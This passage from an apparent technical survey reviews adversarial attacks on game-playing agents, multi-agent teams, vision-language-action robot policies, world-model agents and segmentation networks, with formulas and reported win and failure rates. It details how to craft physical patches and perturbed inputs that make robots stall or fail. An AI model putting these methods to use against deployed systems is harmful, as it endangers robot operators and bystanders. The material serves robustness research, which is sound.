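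They also define a program as human-robust if a person of ordinary skill, taking over for a few moves at any point in a game, would never reliably get a much better result than the program. KataGo fails this test whenever a person would simply capture the group inside the ring.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in the middle of a cyclic attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker's win rate fell to 0%, but rose to 92% after further training against the defended program. This training used 8% as much compute as the defence. The 92% figure is reported without a search budget. Against the newest network tested, from May 2024, an attacker that builds an unusually large ring won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. Its training used 9% as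 much compute as the network's, but most of that went into earlier attackers that it built on, and the last stage used only 0.7%.

The December 2023 network also had a weakness unrelated to rings. A new attacker got it to give away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions made the recapture illegal. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits. In early 2024 the developers added positions from the gift attack to KataGo's training, and the May 2024 network won all 200 test games against it. They also added positions from a cyclic attacker, whose win rate fell from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Known attacks are easy to block this way, but the large-ring attacker still beat the network trained to block both.

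Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds of training. In each round, the defender trained by playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the new defender. At 256 visits, each defender beat the previous round's attacker in more than 95% of games. Defence training took 282 GPU-days in total, compared with 5,114 for the attacks, so the compute needed to find new attacks limited the number of rounds.

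To test the final defender, the researchers trained a new attacker that had not been part of the earlier rounds, starting from an early checkpoint that didn't yet use rings. It rediscovered a form of the cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the defender's compute. The attacker leaves many of its own stones open to capture and then threatens to cut the defender's ring. The defender protects the threatened link instead of capturing one of the exposed stones, and loses the whole ring on the next move. The defence also weakened play in ordinary games. At 4,096 visits, the network from before the nine rounds beat the final defender 66% of the time.

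The last defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer by self-play until it played at about the level of top professionals. The original cyclic attacker, without further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. A version of the attacker trained against the transformer won 78% at 65,536 visits.

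One position on an 11 by 11 board shows how specific the error is. Black is winning, but the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning. When the researchers changed a single stone so that the ring was no longer closed, the estimate dropped to 2%, which is about right.

The attacker used more than four times the transformer's training compute, so the attack was not a low-compute exploit by Tseng and colleagues' own measure. The result leaves largely open how much compute an attack needs. It shows that convolutional networks are not the sole cause of the vulnerability. The researchers suspect self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never see its own blind spots exploited, but they did not test another training method.

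### Giving the victim more search

The table shows the attackers' win rates at different search budgets for the victim. The attackers always used 600 visits. A dash means the paper's main results include no figure for that budget.

| Victim | Attacker | Attacker's share of victim's training compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
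| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, large ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | New, from early checkpoint | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| After nine rounds | New, from original attacker | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

More search always helps the victim, but how much it helps depends on the attack. Two attackers that easily beat the nine-round defender at 512 visits almost never won at 4,096, while the ninth-round attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536. A tester who had only the first two might wrongly conclude that enough search makes the defender safe. One attacker's failure at a high visit count is weak evidence of robustness, especially because training progress is hard to predict. The original cyclic attacker made little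 progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat KataGo at high visit counts.

The gift attack also quickly becomes less effective above 1,024 visits, probably because its damage comes a small, fixed number of moves after the mistake. A slightly deeper search detects the damage in advance. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture, so an attacker can keep the capture beyond the depth of the search.

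The Go expert also tried the attacks by hand on the December 2023 network. He needed more than 20 attempts to win with one cyclic attack at 512 visits, but he won on his third attempt with the large ring at 4,096 visits. He also beat the vision transformer at 65,536 visits.

These results do not show how robust KataGo is in 2026, because Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger, stronger networks that its developers began releasing in May 2024. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still uses the win rate against the 2022 network to describe KataGo's weakness. New attackers succeeded after every fix up to May 2024, which gives some reason to expect that one would succeed against the newer networks, but only a test could confirm it.

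### Finding bad situations without training an opponent

The Go attackers needed thousands of GPU-days. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, a method that uses less compute. It searches for game settings in which a team of agents plays badly, without training an opponent or using gradients, and keeps a varied collection of these settings instead of a single worst case. This can show testers where an agent is weak, but it doesn't produce an opponent that can steer a game from the start into such a setting.

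Legal moves can also make a model break the rules. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) studies models that generate the next move of a board game from the moves so far. One of its attacks tries each legal move $a$ and picks the one that makes an illegal reply most likely:

$$\max_{a} \; \max_{b \,\notin\, W(h,a)} M(b\,|\,h,a),$$

where $h$ is the game so far, $M$ gives the model's probability for the reply $b$, and $W(h,a)$ contains the legal replies. The attack looks only one reply ahead and considers only the likeliest illegal move. If one option leads to a single illegal reply with probability 0.2, and another leads to ten with probability 0.05 each, the attack picks the first. A model that draws its replies at random would break the rules more often after the second.

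Another attack in the paper uses a probe, a small model that predicts the board position from the network's activations. The attack picks the legal move after which the probe's prediction is least accurate, on the theory that a network that represents the board incorrectly will make illegal moves.

### Altering messages between cooperating agents

An attacker can harm a team of agents through the messages they send one another. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) studies an attacker who intercepts messages to one agent at a time and alters them slightly. Unlike the opponents in Go, this attacker perturbs the victim's inputs, but only those from the victim's teammates. The attacker has full white-box access and must choose which agent to attack, which messages to alter, and when and how to alter them.

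The usual loss only pushes the agent off its preferred action, which has the same weakness here as in attacks on observations. Let $Q_{\text{diff}}(a)$ be the gap between the highest action-value and the value of action $a$. Standen and colleagues propose a weighted loss for the attacker to maximise:

$$L_w = \frac{1}{\sum_a Q_{\text{diff}}(a)} \sum_a Q_{\text{diff}}(a)\, \log \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)}}.$$

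Suppose an agent's three actions have values of 5, 4.9 and 0. Their gaps from the best value are 0, 0.1 and 5, so the weights are 0, 0.02 and 0.98. An attacker using the ordinary loss may settle for the second action, which barely hurts the team, while the weighted loss strongly favours the third. The researchers also test a loss that targets only the worst action. It does more damage if it succeeds, but such a large change may be harder to cause.

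To choose the messages, the attacker computes how sensitive the loss is to each one. For the message $m_j$ from agent $j$, this is the sum of the absolute gradients over its entries:

$$P_j = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_{j,k}}\right|.$$

For each agent, the attacker adds up the $k$ highest message scores. It targets the agent with the largest total and alters those $k$ messages, but only when the total exceeds a threshold. For example, suppose the attacker may alter two messages, and an agent receives three with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6. The two highest scores add up to 1.5. If the best total for any other agent is 1.1 and the threshold is 1.2, the attacker now alters the first and third messages to this agent.

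Like the rule for timing attacks on single agents, this score covers only one step at a time. A high score means that a small change to the message has a large effect on the loss, but the team may still lose little reward over the rest of the episode.

Standen and colleagues tested the attack on navigation, pursuit and traffic tasks. In some teams the agents shared their full observations, and in others they had learned what to send. The attack was the strongest in half of the 30 scenarios, where it beat the other attacks by an average of 42%. That average leaves out the scenarios in which another attack did as well or better, so it overstates the general advantage. In almost every scenario, choosing messages by their scores worked about as well as choosing them at random, or better. The attack tended to work better against teams that shared full observations.

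Some teams earned more reward under attack than without it. The researchers conclude that the agents on those teams were not well trained, although the method relies on their action-values and therefore assumes they were.

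## Testing image-driven robots and agents with learned world models

An attacker can act within a victim's view without being a player in a game, for example by leaving a printed card or a patterned ball on the table of a robot that works from camera images. Most recent tests of this kind target vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are networks that take camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bread in the basket", and output the robot's next movements. An action typically consists of seven numbers: three to move the hand, three to turn it and one to control the gripper. Some models output several actions at once, called a chunk. OpenVLA-OFT outputs eight at a time, at 20 actions per second, so it acts for 0.4 seconds before it uses a new image.

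VLA models often learn by imitating recorded demonstrations instead of from rewards. Imitation produces no critic, so an attacker may have no action-value to minimise. Attackers instead look for objects that steer the robot towards a chosen movement, distort the network's internal representation of the scene, or make tasks fail.

The attacker's budget also differs, because it limits the size and position of a single object but not its colours. The attacker cannot adjust the object once it is placed, so the same pattern has to work while the arm and its cameras move, much like a universal perturbation confined to one region.

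Testers usually count a run as successful if the robot completes the task within a fixed number of steps. Robots sometimes fail without any attack, and an adversarial object can also cause failures just by covering part of the view. A fair test therefore also needs a run with no object and a run with a harmless object of the same size.

### Attacks compared with a harmless patch

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) included both comparisons. They used an image generator to produce natural-looking patches that steer a robot towards a fixed action, such as standing still. They tested the patches on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) of ten tasks each.

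OpenVLA, a freely available VLA model, failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% of the time with a harmless one. It failed every time against an attacker who had its weights and 86% of the time against one who saw only its output actions. The second attacker's default budget was about 205,000 queries per patch, which is feasible with a downloaded copy of the model but probably not with someone else's working robot.

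An older, weaker attack did little more than the harmless patch. The researchers adapted it to the same output-only access, and it made OpenVLA fail 42.3% of the time. That is 19 points more than with no patch, but only 3 points more than with the harmless one.

The paper labels some further results "physical", but these also come from simulation. The label means the attacker made the patches using a model trained on recordings of real robots.

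### Seeing only the start of an episode

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, let the attacker see only the first 10 to 40 frames of an episode. The attacker uses these frames to design one patch, which stays in place for the rest of the episode. The attacker also needs some of the model's internal information, such as which parts of the image the model links to each word of the instruction.

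The researchers ran 1,000 simulated episodes per LIBERO suite. When the attacker saw 30 frames, OpenVLA failed 81% of episodes on average. With 10 frames it failed 59%, and the attack was no more effective with 40 frames than with 30.

This test did not include a harmless patch for comparison, which matters most where the attack was weak. In the Spatial suite, OpenVLA failed 33.4% of episodes when the attacker saw 10 frames. In Han and colleagues' simulation, it failed 15.3% of Spatial tasks with no patch and 27% with a harmless one. The comparison is rough because the patches were different, but most of the failures in the 10-frame test may have had nothing to do with the attack's design.

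Wang and colleagues also report a score that counts delays. Suppose a task has a limit of 300 steps, and the robot normally finishes after 150 but takes 225 under attack. The attack added 75 of the 151 extra steps needed to make the robot fail, so it scores about 0.5. A failed task scores 1. In the Spatial suite with 10 frames, the average score was 0.68, twice the failure rate. However, the formula ignores episodes that finish faster than usual, so ordinary variation in speed also raises the score.

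### One patch against several models

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a patch using FastWAM, a surrogate policy to which they had full access, and then tested it on four other policies. Two of these, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, are, like FastWAM, world action models, which combine choosing actions with predicting how the scene will change. The other two, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, are VLA models.

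The patch was a flat 25-centimetre square placed under an object the robot had to handle. The table gives each policy's success rate over 400 simulated episodes per condition, for one of two similar versions of the patch.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used to make the patch) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
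| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

A random pattern caused more than half of the loss for FastWAM but only 7 of the 62 points lost for LaWAM, so the optimised pattern clearly transferred to LaWAM. But it needed the right position. LaWAM still succeeded in 81% to 91% of episodes when the researchers put the patch in the centre of the table or near a corner.

The patch's position also determines which object the robot mishandles. In six tasks with two movable objects, Liu and colleagues moved the patch from beneath the first object to beneath the second. The robot succeeded in only 7 of 300 episodes, but it still handled the first object correctly in 265 of the 293 failures.

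The attacker needed no information from the four victims, but it used camera positions and depth data from the simulator. All five policies also ran in the same simulated scenes, so the test does not show that a patch would transfer to a robot in a different workspace.

### Tests on real robots

Wang and colleagues printed a patch 18 centimetres square and mounted it facing the camera of a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA. With 50 trials per condition, the success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. Drops this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers did not test a plain card of the same size, so we don't know how much of the drop was due to the pattern.

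Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, attacked two VLA models, π0 and RDT, with a patterned ball with a radius of 3 centimetres, designed in simulation using only the models' outputs. On a real two-armed robot, the average success rate over five tasks fell from 60% to 28% for π0 and from 43% to 18% for RDT. The paper doesn't report the number of real-robot trials or any results for a plain ball.

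Their simulated results show why a plain ball would have been a useful comparison. Over 13 tasks on a clear table, the patterned ball lowered π0's average success rate from 77% to 37%. In a harder version with random lighting, surfaces and irrelevant objects, π0 succeeded only 36% of the time even without the ball, and 2% with it. Ordinary visual changes had therefore cost π0 about as much as the attack did on the clear table. (These averages come from the paper's figures for each task. Its own summary row differs slightly.)

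Han and colleagues demonstrated their patch on a real robot arm that was putting bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the printed patch entered the camera's view, resumed when they removed the patch, and stopped again when they put it back. This shows that the patch can work outside a simulator, but not how often it does.

Simulated failure rates do not measure how often a robot in use would fail. Printing changes colours, and a real object can catch the light or end up at an unplanned angle. A simulator also lets a tester paste a patch onto the same part of every image from every camera, but no single object on a table could appear that way. The simulated tests leave out people who might notice the object and any separate controller that limits the robot's movements. These studies mainly count unfinished tasks, so they do not estimate collisions or injuries.

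### What happens after the patch is gone

Removing an adversarial patch restores the robot's view but does not return the robot or the objects around it to where they would have been without the attack. In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage remains after removal, testing OpenVLA-OFT in simulation on 100 episodes each from LIBERO's Long and Goal suites. With the patch always present, success fell from 91% to 9% in Long and from 94% to 20% in Goal. With a random patch, success was 80% in Long and 95% in Goal.

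They then ran the attack for a few chunks, removed the patch, and had the same policy continue from there. They counted the chunks starting when the patch first changed the robot's actions clearly more than a random patch would.

A robot could do badly after an attack for reasons that have nothing to do with optimisation. The patch may have hidden something important, caused large errors of any kind, or kept pushing the robot in one direction. Wu and colleagues used a separate control for each:

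- A random patch covers the same part of the image.
- Random errors, added directly to the robot's actions, match the size of the errors that the optimised patch caused at the same point in the episode. If the patch changed the numbers in an action by 0.1 on average, so does the control, but in a new random direction each time.
- Fixed-direction errors also match in size, but keep one random direction for the whole episode.

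In each case the robot then continues with clean images and the same number of steps left. The effect that the control cannot explain is

$$E_c(k) = \mathrm{SR}_c(k) - \mathrm{SR}_{\text{adv}}(k),$$

where $\mathrm{SR}_c(k)$ is the success rate when control $c$ stops after $k$ chunks, and $\mathrm{SR}_{\text{adv}}(k)$ is the rate when the optimised attack stops at the same point. The table gives the success rates for the Long suite. Without any disturbance, the robot completed all of these episodes.

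| Chunks after the attack takes effect | Optimised patch | Random patch | Random errors | Fixed-direction errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.9% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 92.2% |
| 1 | 70.7% | 93.3% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| 2 | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| 5 | 36.2% | 95.7% | 89.9% | 87.0% |

After five chunks, or two seconds, the robot recovered from the optimised attack in 36.2% of 69 episodes, compared with 87% for fixed-direction errors. The difference was 50.7 points (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3), and in the Goal suite it was 46.1 points. Neither the hidden view, the size of the errors nor a steady direction explains a gap this large.

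The controls do not rule out one simpler explanation, because a random direction is rarely the most harmful one. A constant push in a well-chosen direction, such as away from the object, might do as much damage as the patch. The researchers say they have not identified the mechanism.

"Recovery" here means finishing within the step limit. Every failure came from reaching that limit, and no object left the workspace, so some robots might have succeeded with more time. Han and colleagues' arm may have been able to continue so easily because an arm that stands still does not disturb anything.

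Help was less effective when it came later. In a separate test, the researchers left the patch in view and switched to a version of the policy retrained to withstand such attacks. In the Long suite, success was 47% when they switched after one chunk and 21% after five, compared with 8% without a switch. Each run had only 26 episodes.

Testers who repeat this experiment need to check that their simulator resumes episodes correctly. LIBERO's standard saved state leaves out some information, including the gripper controller's current command, and this omission alone can change the robot's next action. Wu and colleagues used only saved states from which an unaltered replay reproduced the original episode exactly.

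### Attacking the parts of an agent with a world model

A world model learns to predict what follows an action. In agents of the Dreamer family, it works on a compressed internal state instead of full images. Before a new image arrives, the model predicts a distribution $p(z_t)$ over the next state. It then uses the image to form a corrected estimate, $q(z_t)$. The policy and the critic take this estimate and a memory of earlier steps as input. During training, the agent also practises on episodes generated by the world model.

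*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that attacks these parts separately. The attacker has full access to the agent and alters its images within a max-norm budget, using either one gradient step or ten. Only the attacker's objective changes. The researchers tested four Dreamer-type agents on 20 simulated tasks, with 20 runs for each result, and identified which objective did the most damage in each of the 80 agent-task combinations.

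| Part under attack | Attacker's objective | Most damaging in |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Lower the estimated value | 32 of 80 |
| Policy's certainty | Make the choice of action more random | 28 of 80 |
| Policy's actions | Change the action probabilities | 12 of 80 |
| Internal state | Move it away from its unattacked value | 4 of 80 |
| World model's prediction | Widen the gap between $p(z_t)$ and $q(z_t)$ | 4 of 80 |

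The critic is the weakest part by this count, but the attacks were close in effect. On ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, an agent called R2-Dreamer kept 35.0% of the maximum score under the critic attack, averaged over several attack budgets. It kept 35.1% when the attacker targeted its actions, 42.1% when the attacker targeted its world model's prediction, and 81.9% under random noise.

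A trained Dreamer agent chooses its actions with the policy alone and uses the critic only during training, so the result doesn't mean that the critic causes the failure. The attack works because the policy and the critic share an internal state, so an image that lowers the critic's estimate can also mislead the policy. This isn't guaranteed, and a similar attack on the PPO agent in Walker2d had almost no effect.

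Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the damage outlasts the attack. On four tasks, R2-Dreamer kept 44% of the maximum score when the critic attack altered every frame, 68% when it altered only the first half of the episode, and 74% when it altered only the second half. It kept 89% when the attack altered every fourth frame. If the harm had stopped with the attack and every frame had mattered equally, attacking either half alone should have left about 70%. The early attack left slightly less, which suggests a small lasting effect.

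The researchers attribute the lasting effect to errors in the agent's memory. But an early attack also leaves the simulated robot in a worse position, as in the patch-removal study. A tester could separate these explanations by restoring the robot's position while keeping the agent's memory, and then restoring the memory while keeping the position.

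## Choosing the attack loss when the output is a structure

The attacks on Dreamer agents had the same budget and differed only in the attacker's objective. An attack on a structured predictor would ideally maximize the task loss, such as the share of wrong words in a transcript or the loss of IoU in a segmented image. The decoder leaves the task loss without a useful gradient, so the attacker has to choose a surrogate.

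### Three substitutes for the task loss

In the "Florence Ford" example, suppose the correct reading is a person and scores 3.5. A city followed by a company scores 3.0, and a person called Florence followed by a company scores 3.2. As an attacker lowers the B-PER score of "Florence", the Hamming loss stays at 0 until the reduction passes 0.5, then jumps to 1. Its gradient is zero on either side of the jump.

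A surrogate loss depends on the scores directly. With $f_y(x)$ for the score of the correct output and $L$ for the task loss, three common choices are

$$L_{\log} = \log \sum_{y'} e^{f_{y'}(x)} - f_y(x),$$

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \max_{y'} \big[f_{y'}(x) + L(y',y)\big] - f_y(x),$$

$$L_{H} = \Pr_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\big[f_y(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(x) < \gamma\big] \; L(\hat{y}, y).$$

The first loss is the training loss of a conditional random field, a model that turns the scores of complete outputs into probabilities with the softmax function. It ignores the task loss, so an output with one wrong tag counts as much as an equally likely one with every tag wrong. The second, the structured hinge loss, uses the output that best combines a high score with a large task loss. *Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) introduced the third, which multiplies the task loss of a wrong output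 $\hat{y}$ by the probability that the correct output's score minus the score of $\hat{y}$ is smaller than a standard normal random number.

The table shows all three as the attacker lowers the B-PER score. For Houdini, $\hat{y}$ is the city and company.

| Reduction in score | Hamming loss | Log loss | Hinge loss | Houdini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.8 | 0.42 |
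| 0.6 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 0.54 |

All three losses rise before the decoder's output changes, as the attacker needs, but they differ in what a high value means. If the attacker pushed the person-and-company reading 10 points ahead of the correct one, the hinge loss would be 10.5, but only one of the two tags would be wrong. Houdini never exceeds the task loss of $\hat{y}$, so when $\hat{y}$ is the decoder's output, a high value guarantees a high task loss.

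This guarantee doesn't help at the start of an attack on a correct prediction, because the decoder's output equals $y$, so the task loss and the whole product are 0. The attacker has to choose another $\hat{y}$, such as the output with the second-highest score.

Houdini's gradient follows from the formula for the normal distribution. Writing $m = f_y(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(x)$ for the lead,

$$\nabla_x L_H = \frac{L(\hat{y},y)}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-m^2/2}\, \big(\nabla_x f_{\hat{y}}(x) - \nabla_x f_y(x)\big).$$

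The decoder runs once to find $\hat{y}$, and ordinary backpropagation then computes the gradient. An older surrogate, the structured probit loss, averages the task loss over random changes to the model's weights and needs hundreds or thousands of decoder runs per step.

For a single complete output, everything in front of the bracket is a positive number. FGSM keeps only the sign of the gradient, so it would make the same change if the attacker maximised $f_{\hat{y}} - f_y$. The task loss then matters only if the attacker uses it to choose $\hat{y}$. The factor $e^{-m^2/2}$ does matter, however, when the attacker sums separate losses over many parts of an output, because it favours the parts that are close to changing. It can also cause numerical problems. If the correct output leads by 20, the factor is $e^{-200}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

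### Houdini on body poses and street scenes

Cisse and colleagues first attacked a network that locates a person's joints in a photograph. The usual measure counts a joint as correct if the predicted position is within half a head size of the true one, but the network's training loss is the squared error of a score map for each joint. They used the highest-scoring position outside the permitted distance as $\hat{y}$.

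On 3,000 images, attacks using the Houdini loss reduced the share of correct joints to zero within about 100 iterations, while attacks using the training loss had not done so after 300. The Houdini attacks also changed the images less, with a final root-mean-square change of 0.0048 per pixel compared with 0.0093. On a network that segments street scenes, halving the mean IoU required a change of 0.0026 with Houdini and 0.0037 with the training loss.

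The advantage shrank when the attacker wanted one particular output. At the end of the runs, the changes were 0.0079 and 0.0089 for poses and almost equal for street scenes (0.0392 and 0.0389).

The street-scene comparison may also overstate Houdini's advantage, because the attack it was compared with was weak. A segmentation network is usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over all pixels, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives a pixel's correct class. This loss works well for training but badly for attacks.

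### Why summed cross-entropy wastes the budget

Suppose a model assigns each of an image's four pixels to one of two classes. A pixel's margin $m$ is the score of its correct class minus the score of the other class. The model classifies the pixel correctly when $m$ is positive, and the pixel's cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. The model already gets pixels 1 and 2 wrong. The attacker can lower the margins of either pixels 1 and 2 or pixels 3 and 4 by up to 2.5, but this raises the margins of the other two pixels by the same amount.

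| | Margins of pixels 1 and 2 | Margins of pixels 3 and 4 | Summed cross-entropy | Wrong pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | −3 | 2 | 6.35 | 2 |
| Push pixels 1 and 2 | −5.5 | 4.5 | 11.03 | 2 |
| Push pixels 3 and 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3.90 | 4 |

The attacker could make every pixel wrong, but the summed loss is much higher when it pushes the two pixels that are already wrong further from their correct labels. More iterations would not help, since the worse attack has the higher loss. The gradient is also larger for those two pixels from the start. As a pixel's margin falls, its loss rises at the rate $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. This rate is 0.95 for pixels 1 and 2, which are already wrong, but only 0.12 for pixels 3 and 4.

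A classifier assigns one label per image, so raising the loss further after an error does not weaken the attack. An image with a million pixels gives the attacker more freedom than this example, but the attacker must still divide the same small change among the pixels.

### Reweighting the pixels

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, split the loss into one sum over the pixels that are still right and another over those already wrong. At step $t$ of $T$, the attacker maximises

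$$\frac{1-\lambda_t}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{right}} L_i + \frac{\lambda_t}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{wrong}} L_i, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{t-1}{2T},$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels and $L_i$ is the cross-entropy of pixel $i$. The first step ignores wrong pixels, so in the example it pushes pixels 3 and 4. By the last step, the two groups have nearly equal weight.

A loss that simply ignores misclassified pixels throughout the attack can let them become correct again. Suppose pixel 4 had a margin of 4 and the budget allowed a larger shift. After pixel 3 flipped, the attacker would keep pushing pixel 4, and once the shift passed 3, pixels 1 and 2 would be correct again. They would then re-enter the loss and pull the shift back, so the attack could oscillate without settling.

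In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) use this masked cross-entropy in one of their attacks, despite this risk. Another attack replaces cross-entropy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. The divergence is bounded, and its gradient goes to zero as a pixel becomes confidently wrong, so it needs no mask.

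Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, use a family of losses in which the attacker can choose where the gradient is strongest:

$$L_q(p) = \frac{1-p^{1-q}}{1-q}.$$

As $q$ approaches 1, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^{1-q}$, which for $q<1$ shrinks the influence of pixels that are already wrong. The gradient with respect to a pixel's scores is largest near $p = (1-q)/(2-q)$. At $q=-2$ this is 0.75, so the attack concentrates on pixels the model still gets right with some confidence. At $q=0$ it is 0.5. In the four-pixel example, the total loss with $q=0$ is 2.14 without an attack, 2.01 after the wasteful push and 2.49 after the push that makes all four pixels wrong, so here the more damaging push has the higher loss.

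No single value of $q$ was best in all of Matyasko and colleagues' tests, so their attack steadily increases $q$ from −2 to 1. They chose this schedule using separate validation images.

### Attacking mean IoU

These losses count pixels, whereas mean IoU gives every class equal weight. It also pools each class's pixels over the whole test set, so an attacker cannot compute it from one image. Croce and colleagues get round this with an upper bound. Dropping the false positives from the denominator of the IoU can only raise it:

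$$\mathrm{IoU}_c \le \frac{TP_c}{TP_c+FN_c}.$$

The right-hand side is the share of class $c$'s pixels that the model classifies correctly. To lower the average of this share over the classes, the attacker divides each pixel's masked cross-entropy by the number of pixels of that class in the training data. If road pixels are nine times as common as pedestrian pixels, each pedestrian pixel then gets nine times the weight of a road pixel.

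SEA, the ensemble attack by Croce and colleagues, runs three attacks of 300 iterations each, one with this loss, one with the plain masked cross-entropy and one with the Jensen–Shannon loss. For pixel accuracy, the tester keeps the most damaging result for each image. For mean IoU, the tester starts with the attack that does best overall, then goes image by image and switches to another attack wherever that lowers the overall mean IoU.

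The table compares attacks on one adversarially trained model for PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 object classes and a background class. Without an attack, the model had a pixel accuracy of 92.7% and a mean IoU of 75.2%. The SEA results come from Croce and colleagues, and the rest from Matyasko and colleagues.

| Attack | Accuracy at 8/255 | Mean IoU at 8/255 | Accuracy at 12/255 | Mean IoU at 12/255 |
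|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed cross-entropy | 77.2% | 45.8% | 53.1% | 23.2% |
| SegPGD | 73.0% | 39.1% | 35.9% | 11.6% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 74.0% | 41.5% | 38.4% | 15.2% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 73.8% | 40.4% | 31.5% | 10.1% |
| TsallisPGD | 72.8% | 39.0% | 30.7% | 9.7% |
| SEA (three attacks) | 71.7% | 34.6% | 28.1% | 5.5% |
| Several fixed values of $q$ | 71.2% | 36.3% | 27.2% | 7.3% |

TsallisPGD is the strongest single attack here, with the best average rank over 21 combinations of model, dataset and budget, though it often beats the next best attack by less than a percentage point. The two combined attacks do more damage but use several times as many iterations. SEA lowers mean IoU the most, probably because it is the only attack in the table with a class-balanced loss.

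Some of the apparent effect of a loss comes from the search method. Matyasko and colleagues used the same search method for every loss. It adapts its step size and starts with a budget twice the permitted size, then shrinks the budget to that size. With this method, SegPGD reduced accuracy to 35.9% at 12/255. In Croce and colleagues' earlier comparison, it had reduced accuracy to 45.3% on the same kind of model with the same number of iterations.

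All these attacks need the model's gradients, and SEA includes no black-box attack to detect models that seem robust only because their gradients are obscured. *FSPGD* (2025) proposes a surrogate-based attack that lowered mean IoU more on average than RP-PGD, an earlier attack on segmentation models.

### Looking for the smallest change that works

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, treat the worst damage within a fixed budget and the smallest budget for a given amount of damage as separate measures of robustness. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, look for the smallest budget, as Szegedy and colleagues did for classifiers:

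$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to at least 99\% of the pixels being wrong.}$$

A Cityscapes street scene has about two million pixels, so the problem has about as many conditions. The ALMA prox attack gives each pixel its own penalty, whose weight grows while the pixel is still classified correctly and shrinks once it is misclassified. Over the run, the attack also gradually drops up to 1% of the pixels, starting with the hardest to change. Otherwise, the penalties on a few such pixels would keep growing and enlarge the whole perturbation.

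Each iteration has two parts. The first is a gradient step that lowers the penalties. The second shrinks the perturbation, and an ordinary gradient does this poorly because the max norm depends only on the largest entry. Rony and colleagues instead replace the perturbation $\delta$ with

$$\arg\min_{p}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|p-\delta\|_2^2 + \lambda\|p\|_\infty,$$

while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The first term keeps the new perturbation close to the old one, and the second rewards a smaller maximum. The solution cuts all large entries down to a common level. With $\lambda = 0.2$, for example, the perturbation (0.5, 0.3, 0.1) becomes (0.3, 0.3, 0.1). A short numerical search finds the right level.

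On one widely used Cityscapes network with standard training, the median perturbation that made the network misclassify 99% of pixels was 0.24/255. DAG, an earlier attack designed for segmentation, needed about 6/255. PGD with summed cross-entropy failed on more than half the images at any size, even though the researchers searched over perturbation budgets for it. They could not include Houdini because its code was not public, so its strength relative to the later attacks is unknown.

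Rounding to 8 bits would erase a change of 0.24/255, as it would many of PA-AD's changes to Atari frames. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that none of the attacks they tested produces a valid 8-bit image, so an attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file would need a larger change.

### Adversarial training for segmentation

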